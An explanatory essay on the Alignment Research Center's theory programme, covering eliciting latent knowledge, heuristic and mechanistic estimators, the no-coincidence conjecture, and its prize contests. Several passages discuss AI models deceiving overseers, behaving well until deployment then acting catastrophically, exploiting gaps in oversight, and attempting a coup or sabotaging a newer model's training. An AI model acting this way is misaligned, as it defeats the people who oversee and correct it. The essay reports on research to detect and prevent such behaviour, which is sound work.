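Theorists are also used to switching between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists. Another commenter quoted Nancy Lynch, known for impossibility results in distributed computing, who has recommended alternating between the two whenever one gets stuck. Similarly, if Christiano couldn't find a strategy that survived, he planned to try to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he counted as a second kind of success.

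Mark Xu gives a small example of such an obstacle in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (Xu, 2022). Let d mean that the diamond is there, and let h₁ and h₂ mean that someone has hacked camera 1 or camera 2. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

x₁ = d or h₁
x₂ = d or h₂

An honest reporter could answer d. It shouldn't answer "x₁ and x₂", because this is also true when a thief has hacked both cameras and taken the diamond. If any hack affects both cameras, then h₁ and h₂ are the same quantity, h, and both cameras show "d or h". Swapping d and h leaves this formula unchanged, so no method that uses only the formulas can tell which letter stands for the diamond.

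This impossibility argument is complete, and a theorist can check every step. Its implications are much harder to determine for a real vault, where a diamond and a hacked camera differ in many ways that the formulas leave out. Xu recommends returning to the real case and asking what structure the toy model lacks. He notes that people often solve particular instances of NP-hard problems extremely quickly, although no known method is fast on all of them.

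Definitions are the main thing missing from ARC's version. A theorist may also begin with a vague hard case, such as a graph with two dense clusters and two edges between them, but anyone who doubts it can ask for the full list of points and edges. Nobody can specify a story about the world that completely. Christiano acknowledged that this was a real difference and would make it "way harder to get traditional theorists on board".

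Honest reporting has no formal definition either. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it "knows" this. Christiano and colleagues gave informal tests for such knowledge, but wrote that until someone solves the problem "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They thought this was good enough for now because the failures they had found were blatant. For example, there is little to dispute when a model predicts the footage correctly by representing a fake diamond, then answers that the real one is still there. They would regard it as progress if a proposal were good enough that people disagreed about whether the model really knew.

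This is a reasonable way for a small group to work, but it gives an outside theorist little to publish, because there is no theorem to prove and a counterexample counts only if other people find it plausible. Christiano's best precedent was modern cryptography, whose founders also began with stories about how someone might learn part of a secret. They later arrived at exact definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an attacker with limited computing power no useful information about the original. So a field can start this way and become rigorous, but the example doesn't show how often that happens, because research programmes that stayed vague are much harder to remember.

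### How much ARC claimed

Christiano's claim was fairly modest. In *My research methodology* he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work, meaning that nobody can think of a plausible way for it to fail, and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method. Much of his optimism came from experience with mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he felt that people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. But he applied this reasoning only to the worst-case version of alignment, and called the real one "a messy practical problem".

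If the theoretical work succeeded, he expected it to produce "some convincing arguments and some years of trying-and-failing" to find a plausible failure, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments would then have to measure quantities that theory left open, such as whether the aligned version costs 1.01 times as much as the ordinary one or 101 times. He thought there would probably be orders of magnitude more practical work than theoretical work. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

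Christiano and colleagues called ELK one of the most exciting open problems in alignment theory and suggested that it might contain much of the subject's difficulty. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would substantially change the outlook.

They also sketched how a solution to ELK might fit into a larger strategy. Developers would use it to find out what an AI system's plans would really do to people, and then reward the system accordingly. But they saw many potential problems at every step. Even if the strategy worked perfectly, training might produce a model that behaved well until it was deployed and then acted catastrophically. They believed the techniques needed for ELK would probably help with this too, but did not show how to solve it.

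ARC offered a way of doing research that it hoped would work, not a reduction in the theorist's sense, which is a proof that a solution to one problem can be used to solve another. ARC had no exact statement of alignment to reduce, and its statement of ELK was informal. It did not claim that solving ELK would solve alignment, though a mathematician could have read it that way.

### Is the bar too high?

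Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, described a failure story in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in all the circumstances they considered, and then the overlooked one occurs. This is always possible because people can't think of everything. If it counts as a plausible story, it seems that no training method can pass.

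Christiano replied that he wanted to know what the rule was and why it would lead the model to kill people. He would keep adding details until he either found a contradiction or found the story plausible enough. He agreed that deciding when to stop required discretion, since nobody could fill in every number in a large network. Shah didn't think this made the method bad, but he doubted he could use it because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's intuitions. That is a practical problem for an organisation that wants newcomers to do this work, because they can learn the method from the ELK report but also have to learn Christiano's sense of which stories are plausible.

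Another commenter, Ofer, suggested a more specific obstacle for methods that rely on AI assistants. Any model clever enough to help with alignment might also be clever enough to deceive people in ways they can't detect without another such model. Ofer compared this to evolution. The first mammal was simple enough to be safe but couldn't have helped, humans might be able to help but aren't simple enough to be safe, and no species in between seems to have been both safe and able to help. The comparison is loose because evolution wasn't a search for such a species, but Ofer pointed out that developers don't know how to search for such a model.

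Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, asked why Christiano wasn't more pessimistic, given that cryptographic systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure in practice. Christiano suspected that someone with a theoretical background could usually have described the attacks in advance, since they fell outside what the proofs covered. He also found the analogy imperfect, because much of alignment is about not creating an adversary, whereas in cryptography one already exists.

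In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021), Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two situations that he thinks researchers often confuse, as he once did. In the first, a misaligned system is looking for a way past its overseers and will use any gap they leave, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. The second is training, where gradient descent doesn't search for dangerous models. If such models exist but training hardly ever finds them, Shlegeris argues, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

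Under the worst-case standard, the breaker in the diamond example only has to show that a human simulator would score as well as a direct translator, not that training would find the simulator. Christiano and colleagues accepted that it wasn't obvious which one gradient descent would produce, but said the possibility of getting the simulator was enough to worry them. A proposal that produced the translator 99 times in 100 would fail their test. But an estimate that failures are rare is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, as quicksort's trouble with sorted lists shows.

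Shlegeris also gives a reason for using the stricter standard, drawn from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. On this view, ARC can try to deal with a story it admits is far-fetched, as long as the pessimistic assumptions haven't made the problem impossible.

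The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". For example, real networks might represent objects in ways that make honest answers easy to learn, but the breaker is free to imagine a network that doesn't. ARC accepts this limitation because it can reject ideas quickly on paper. Christiano and colleagues thought they could test many strategies in the time it would take to implement one, including strategies for models more capable than any that existed.

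A commenter on *My research methodology* objected that this speed was misleading, because one story is enough to reject a method, but accepting one requires a much slower argument about all plausible stories. Christiano replied that ARC was a long way from having a method whose failures were hard to imagine, so it could expect to keep working quickly for some time.

The speed also makes mistaken rejections hard to notice. When ARC discards a good strategy on paper, nobody there builds it and sees it work, whereas later experiments may expose a bad strategy that ARC has accepted. Christiano's remedy was to do theoretical and applied work in parallel, partly because experiments might reveal facts that make alignment easier. ARC later moved towards average-case statements, which allow for rare failures.

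## The mathematical problems and prizes offered to theorists

In 2022 ARC began publishing problems that theorists could work on without judging whether a story about a vault was plausible. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) posed the earliest in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Becker-Kahn later criticised. They wanted exact rules for presuming that two quantities are independent, which mathematicians often do informally.

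### Estimates that anyone can revise

The Alignment Research Center's main example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A random whole number x up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If x being prime had no bearing on whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², giving about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,200 pairs. The estimate keeps growing with N, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

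The estimate improves when it accounts for divisibility. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the chance again. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 6,900. The true count is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap arises because primes are more common among the smaller numbers than 1/ln N suggests.

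A new observation can also overturn an estimate. Until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, the same reasoning gives probability 1 to the false statement that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. Its probabilities therefore account for chance but not for a relationship that nobody has noticed.

To formalize such reasoning, Christiano and colleagues started from the proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator would take a formal expression for a number X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and return a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It would have to give a guess even with no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because one person may find a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it, whereas a single valid proof settles a question.

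They wanted an estimator with six properties:

- The estimate of a constant c is c.
- With the same arguments, Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y).
- For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments anyone adds.
- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments leaves it unchanged too.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

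They knew of no estimator that had all six. Simple candidates fail. For example, an estimator could return the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

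Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, the natural first estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse.

They suggested circuits as a simpler place to start. A Boolean circuit takes bits and combines them with operations such as AND and OR into one output bit. The task is to estimate how often that bit is 1 when the inputs are random. If an argument shows that the output is the AND of ten apparently unrelated values, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the estimate should be 1/1,024. If a further argument shows that two of the ten are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 1/512.

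Treating every operation as independent can give the wrong answer. For one three-input circuit in the paper, it gives 30/64 instead of 2/8 because two of the AND gates share an input. ARC's best attempt tracked selected correlations between gates, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

A complexity theorist could start on the circuit problem immediately, but it is less clear what would count as solving it, because the fourth and sixth properties depend on the words "irrelevant" and "related", which the paper leaves informal. ARC also wanted the estimator to accept good arguments and reject spurious ones, but had no definition of "spurious".

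ARC proposed testing an estimator on examples where experts would be astonished by any large revision to the accepted answer. One example concerns SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data into 256 bits. Each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs of that length should have a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Once given the right argument, the estimator should stay near the accepted answer even if an adversary adds misleading arguments. Because a program could pass by storing the answers, ARC expected to keep a large private set of examples for testing. This is more like how people evaluate machine learning systems than how theorists settle a conjecture.

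### A coincidence in a reversible circuit

Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the subject in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). He adapted Gowers's no-coincidence principle to circuits, proposing that any surprising behaviour should have a short deductive argument that explains it. ARC published a precise conjecture in this spirit in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

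The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) mean that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of its input, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

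- For every circuit C with P(C), there exists a π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, such that V accepts C and π.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

In symbols, with π always limited to polynomial length:

∃V: [∀C: P(C) ⇒ ∃π: V(C, π) = 1] and Pr_C[∃π: V(C, π) = 1] ≤ 0.01

A single verifier must work for all circuits, but the advice can differ for each circuit, and nobody needs a practical way to find it. Either condition is trivial by itself, since a verifier that accepts everything meets the first and one that rejects everything meets the second.

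A small case shows why P(C) would be a coincidence. For n = 5, the circuit has 15 bits, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of its inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all 15-bit strings, each of those inputs has a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that ends in five zeros, so about 32 of them should give one. The chance that none do is roughly (31/32)¹⁰²⁴, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. In general, the chance is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is near 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

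Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and the advice could point this out. ARC conjectures that every such circuit has some structure that advice can express, although the structure may be too complicated for a person to follow.

The advice doesn't have to prove that a circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Each of the 2ⁿ ways to set the middle bits has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of a hit, so there is about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of no hits. The verifier must accept whichever of these circuits happen to have the property. ARC's solution is to let the verifier accept a circuit because its first n bits are unchanged, even though it will then also accept many similar circuits without the property. This is allowed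 because such circuits are very rare among random ones.

ARC pitched the conjecture to complexity theorists as a much weaker version of NP = coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. A single input that breaks the property is enough to show that a circuit lacks it, but showing that a circuit has it apparently requires ruling out 2²ⁿ inputs. If NP equalled coNP, there would also be short proofs that a circuit has the property, but most complexity theorists think the two classes are different. ARC's version allows the verifier to be wrong about a small share of random circuits, which ARC believed was a new way to weaken the statement.

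A short reduction shows how hard the exact problem is. Take any ordinary circuit D with n inputs and build a reversible circuit that leaves (x, y, z) alone if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input whose last part, z, is all zeros gives an output that ends in zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has the property exactly when D never outputs 1, and testing for that is a standard coNP-complete problem. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" at this point, where the argument needs "unsatisfiable".)

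ARC wrote that changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. De Bona, a computer scientist who had left an assistant professorship for independent research on alignment, needed only a blog post to correct this claim and build on the conjecture. The claim can't be literally true, because a verifier that rejected every random circuit would also reject the few that have the property, breaking the first condition. The comparison works if the percentage refers only to circuits without the property, a restriction that makes very little difference to the 99% version. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona proved that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

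ARC had already discarded two versions. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but a verifier could ignore the advice and test for this by trying a few random inputs. In the second, the coincidence was a circuit with 2n inputs and n outputs that never produced all zeros, which sampling may fail to detect. The second failed because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output, so the supposed coincidence wasn't surprising. ARC was prepared to revise the reversible version too if somebody found a similar trick.

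The conjecture partly addresses Becker-Kahn's complaint that ARC hadn't explained why its open problems were worth solving. ARC said that if the conjecture were false, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and choose another research direction. A theorist could therefore affect ARC's plans by disproving it. Trying to prove it is less promising, because ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, so somebody might find a verifier that works and never be able to prove that it does.

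### Competing with random sampling

Even if explanations exist, the conjecture does not show how to use them. In *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), ARC set itself a more practical standard, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that an estimator working from the network's weights can be at least as accurate, given the same computing time and a suitable explanation.

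Let M be an architecture, θ its weights and M_θ(c, x) its output on two random bit strings, c and x. The principle is that for every M there exists an estimator G, such that for every θ there exists an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G runs in at most a constant times the time needed to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
- On average over c, the squared error of G(θ, π, c, ε) as an estimate of the mean of M_θ(c, x) over x is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x, also averaged over c.
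- G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error must be no worse than that of the mean of 10,000 samples. ARC's first version of the statement had only x, so π could contain the answer and G could copy it out. The string c prevents this. If c has 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different averages to estimate, and no explanation of reasonable length can list them.

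The statement combines worst-case and average-case guarantees. It must hold for every θ, including one chosen by an adversary, but only on average over c. In ARC's simplest test cases, θ is empty and c contains random weights, so the guarantee is purely average-case and an estimator can meet it despite failing badly on a few networks.

"Mechanistic" remains the informal part. ARC researcher Michael Winer illustrates it with a problem from number theory in the center's post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) is +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

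Suppose someone calculates λ for 1,000 of these numbers and the results add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are like these, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its values are unrelated, so its first estimate is 0. The 1,000 known values then change only their own share of the total, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000004.

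If the values behave like unrelated coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is much better. The average of a billion such flips usually lies within about 0.00003 of zero, and a surplus of 40 in 1,000 is ordinary chance. But if λ were +1 everywhere, then after 1,000 results sampling would give exactly the right answer, while the mechanistic estimate would be about a millionth. ARC accepts this because it thinks such a striking pattern would have an explanation, which somebody could supply as π. The principle therefore relies on the same intuition as the conjecture about circuits.

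The benefit should be greatest for rare events. In one of ARC's examples, a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. An estimator that used the independence of the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

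An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. For every training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that takes about as long, follows the same random choices and builds up the explanation π as the network learns. If it took exactly as long, training and explaining a network would together take twice as much computation as training alone.

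### Passing statistics through a random network

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, over random inputs. Each hidden layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. The weights and inputs are both drawn at random from bell curves, but the average is taken over the inputs only, for a particular set of weights.

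The method is cumulant propagation, which appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper. Cumulants are statistics such as the mean, the variance, the covariance of two quantities, and measures of how three or more quantities vary together. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, where every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. It uses these to estimate the first layer's cumulants, uses those to estimate the second layer's, and continues until it estimates the mean of the output.

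A single neuron shows how the algorithm can carry out a step without running the network. If the neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, the sum has variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. Replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 2. Later layers are harder because their inputs depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves, so the algorithm also needs the higher cumulants.

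The algorithm can track more cumulants with a larger budget. In the Alignment Research Center's first sketch, it keeps cumulants up to order d, where d is the largest whole number with n^d < 1/ε². For a network of width n = 256 and a budget equal to 1/ε² = 100,000 samples, d is 2 because 256² is 65,536, so the algorithm tracks means, variances and covariances. It adds third-order cumulants only when the budget exceeds 256³, or about 16.8 million, samples.

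For a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best algorithm takes at most a constant times n/ε², a factor of n faster. This guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks, so Hilton and his co-authors also tested networks with four hidden layers of width 256. Their best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With about as much computation as N samples would need, they sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when those probabilities were 100 times smaller than 1/N.

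The algorithm works less well on deeper networks. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, because every network starts out random, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

ARC has found similar estimators for problems that don't look like neural networks. One problem is to estimate how often a random direction lies on the positive side of all k random planes through the origin. The algorithm takes the planes one at a time. After each, it replaces its running answer with the best low-degree polynomial approximation, whose average it can calculate exactly. Related methods estimate how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a matrix whose entries are each randomly +1 or −1.

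This variety helps with recruitment, because mathematicians can start from objects they already know. Winer describes the work as "great for parcelling out to academics", since one could extend it to transformers, another to Turing machines and a third to something from condensed matter physics. *Competing with sampling* begins and ends with invitations to apply for a job and lists several open cases, including the random recurrent network, which uses the same weights at every step. ARC thought solving this case might be major progress towards the general principle.

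### Two early prizes

ARC began paying outsiders for ideas before it had any of these formal problems. In January and February 2022 it offered prizes for training strategies that might elicit latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and rewarded more than a quarter of them, spending $274,000 in total. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

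The contest was a way to find researchers, and it resembled the job closely because entrants played the same game of builder and breaker as ARC's own staff. Some entrants also treated it as a test of themselves. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one wrote that they had spent a lot of time in blind alleys, which "may or may not say something about my fitness for the field", and had picked up some basics of machine learning.

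In 2023 the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems about positive semidefinite matrices. The contest required no knowledge of alignment. Tables of covariances are always positive semidefinite, so a natural question is whether the entries in a partly filled table could be the covariances of any real set of quantities.

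Suppose four quantities each have variance 1. The correlation is 0.9 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth, but −0.9 between the first and fourth. Each of these correlations is possible alone, but all four can't hold together, whatever the two missing correlations are, because two quantities connected by a chain of such strong positive correlations can't have such a strong negative correlation with each other.

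In the first problem, a contestant gets m entries of an n × n table, including the diagonal, and must determine whether the gaps can be filled to make the table positive semidefinite. The algorithm must run in time proportional to nm, apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 rows and 10,000 known entries, that is around ten million steps, whereas standard methods for a full table take around a billion. The second problem gives the contestant a matrix A and a list of m positions in the product AAᵀ. The contestant must find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those positions, within the same time limit. AAᵀ itself meets this condition, but calculating all of it takes too long.

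ARC would also pay for a proof that no such algorithm exists, under any hardness assumption that had appeared in the literature. Complexity theorists would have found these terms familiar, and some well-established researchers responded. But in December 2023, ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reported no complete solutions and three partial prizes of $500 each. One went to Elad Hazan, a Princeton computer scientist, for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper. Another went to Shalev Ben-David, a complexity theorist at the University of Waterloo, for a reduction to the gamma-2 norm, a known quantity. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared the third for analyzing why the first problem was hard.

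In the prize-winning comment on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, Bagchi and Stavrianos considered filling every missing entry with zero. Testing the resulting matrix means checking whether its smallest eigenvalue is negative, and they doubted that anyone could do this quickly to high precision. ARC wanted a running time that grew only with the logarithm of the precision. For an error of one part in a million, this would multiply the running time by about 20, rather than by a factor that might be in the thousands or more. Bagchi and Stavrianos's argument suggested that this was unattainable, but did not prove it.

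Christiano reached a similar view while the contest was still open. In an update to *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, he wrote that he no longer expected new entries to win and wouldn't recommend that anybody start working on the problems. Less than three weeks after the results, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions to the weaker versions of the problems that ARC had guessed were solvable.

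ARC paid a total of $1,500 and learned that it was not overlooking a simple solution to the problems, but the contest was a poor introduction to its work. ARC had already warned in a hiring post that year that the problems were unusually self-contained, and in 2026 it said its earlier prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". "Less central" fits the matrix problems better than the earlier prize, which ARC offered when eliciting latent knowledge was its main subject.

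The matrix contest nevertheless provides the clearest link between a prize and later work at ARC. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) named Stavrianos among the ARC researchers, visitors and collaborators behind a new set of test cases. He did not say whether Stavrianos was a researcher, visitor or collaborator, or whether Stavrianos's involvement was connected to the prize.

### Tiny networks and a public contest

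In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks, and invited interpretability researchers to explain them. It offered no prize money. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas large language models have billions. ARC believes it more or less fully understands networks with up to 32 parameters. It had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, but failed.

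The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers in sequence and picks out the position of the second largest. It has 16 hidden neurons, with 16 input weights, 16 × 16 = 256 weights that carry information from one step to the next, and 10 × 16 = 160 output weights.

For ARC, an explanation of such a network is a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Guessing 10% accuracy because there are ten possible answers would be a very crude explanation. ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation, or by "surprise accounting", which measures how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation. Hilton wrote that merely matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough. AlgZoo therefore openly presents the part of the job that remains unsolved, and it gives a sense of how far random networks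 are from trained ones.

ARC offered prize money again, and more of it, in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it launched in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random multilayer perceptron and estimates its average outputs. AIcrowd ranks entries by their squared error on networks the program hasn't seen, and reduces the error score of entries that use less computation than the limit. The organisers changed the networks twice, as AIcrowd describes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

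| Round | Hidden layers and width | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 8 layers of 256 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 32 layers of 256 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 16 layers of 1,024 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In every round, a contestant who simply sampled could have run the network on roughly 65,000 inputs within the limit and averaged the results.

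The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC wanted whatever method performed best, mechanistic or not, though it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. But the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, explicitly to help methods like cumulant propagation compete.

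The Phase 1 result is evidence that ARC's methods were not yet the practical choice for deep random networks. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is about what algorithms exist, not what contestants can find in six weeks. ARC's theorem also applies to networks that are very wide for their depth, and 32 layers of width 256 was a hard test. The change in Phase 2 makes that contest a less neutral comparison.

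Most of the prize money was for the best scores, including $50,000 for first place in Phase 2. ARC reserved $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic contribution, which it would judge from a technical write-up. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards these prizes at its discretion to the method that most improves its understanding. It was less interested in finely tuned constants or opaque code from language models. ARC would learn much more about a possible colleague from such a write-up than from a leaderboard position.

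Most contestants didn't publish an account of their methods. A participant compiled *A technique census of Phase 1* from the accounts that were public. One of these covered 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had scored better than its own. Nearly all of those 864 were undocumented, which the participant attributed to contestants gaining nothing by publishing when the prize is for score. The rules partly correct this by requiring prize-winners to release their code under an open-source licence, as AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* explained. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened.

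ARC's announcement of the contest, which did not mention jobs, encouraged contestants to use as much AI help as they liked. ARC wanted better algorithms, but it also wanted to find out how much progress contestants could make with language models. It was pleased that some of its central problems had become a matter of improving a well-defined score, since AI systems were rapidly getting better at that kind of work.

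### A conjecture that an AI model disproved

Six months later ARC had a more painful lesson in what AI could do with a well-defined problem. Its researchers had been working on a stronger form of the matching sampling principle, in which a mechanistic estimator would strictly beat sampling. Their measure was "cumulative squared error", the total of an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows. Sampling's squared error after m samples is proportional to 1/m, so its total is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup.

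This condition was attractive because it is completely formal. If it had been true, ARC might have been able to skip defining "mechanistic" and have AI systems search for estimators with finite totals. The researchers found several such estimators, including one for random logical formulas. About six months into the work, just before they planned to release a paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in a direct collaboration with ARC.

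Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues published *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) on 4 December despite the counterexample. They reported the counterexample alongside the paper, having checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm consults a random function, but it makes the main conjecture, about computing time, very likely false. It does not contradict the matching sampling principle. The researchers considered it a small setback for that principle, but a larger one for their hope of finding a simple formal substitute.

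The project had taken staff and visitors about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues called this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. For theorists considering ARC, this changes the value of the problems it has advertised, because ARC has less need for people to solve problems that it can state completely to outsiders.

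## How much of alignment the mathematical problems capture

ARC's estimation problems are relevant to alignment only because of what ARC hopes to do with the answers. Winer gave his own account of the plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

While a company trains a powerful model, ARC's tools would detect new structure in the network and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator, which works from the weights instead of extrapolating from observed outputs. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator would estimate the probability that the model does something catastrophic, such as attempting a coup or sabotaging a newer model's training so that the newer model attempts one. The company would then adjust the model until the estimate was acceptably low, without needing to see a catastrophic output.

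A theorist can work on the estimator today, but much of the rest has no exact statement.

| Step | How exactly ARC has stated it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate behaviour from the weights | Precisely for random networks, partly in general | A definition of "mechanistic" |
| Detect structure as training adds it | Informally | An account of what kinds of structure there are |
| Turn structure into advice | Partly | A format for the advice, and a worked example |
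| Describe real inputs | Partly | A realistic family of distributions |
| Define a catastrophe, or a good outcome | Informally | A function that scores what the model does |
| Train the model to lower the estimate | Partly | A reason to think the estimate stays accurate |
| Detect good outputs produced for the wrong reasons (optional) | Informally | A mathematical conjecture |

### From a theorem to a safe model

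The firmest result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which contains a proof and experiments. It covers wide networks at initialisation, when their weights are still random and they haven't learned anything, including how to deceive. The general principle is less exact, and the Alignment Research Center calls it a "semi-formalization".

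Winer partly explains why the undefined word "mechanistic" matters for deception. Analysing a network one neuron at a time wouldn't rule out deception, because any deception would lie in how the neurons interact. Winer therefore wants to break the network into simple pieces that can't "conspire", which roughly means that a sensible observer would have no reason to expect their errors to be related.

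Trained networks need advice about their structure, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type." He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compressed description.

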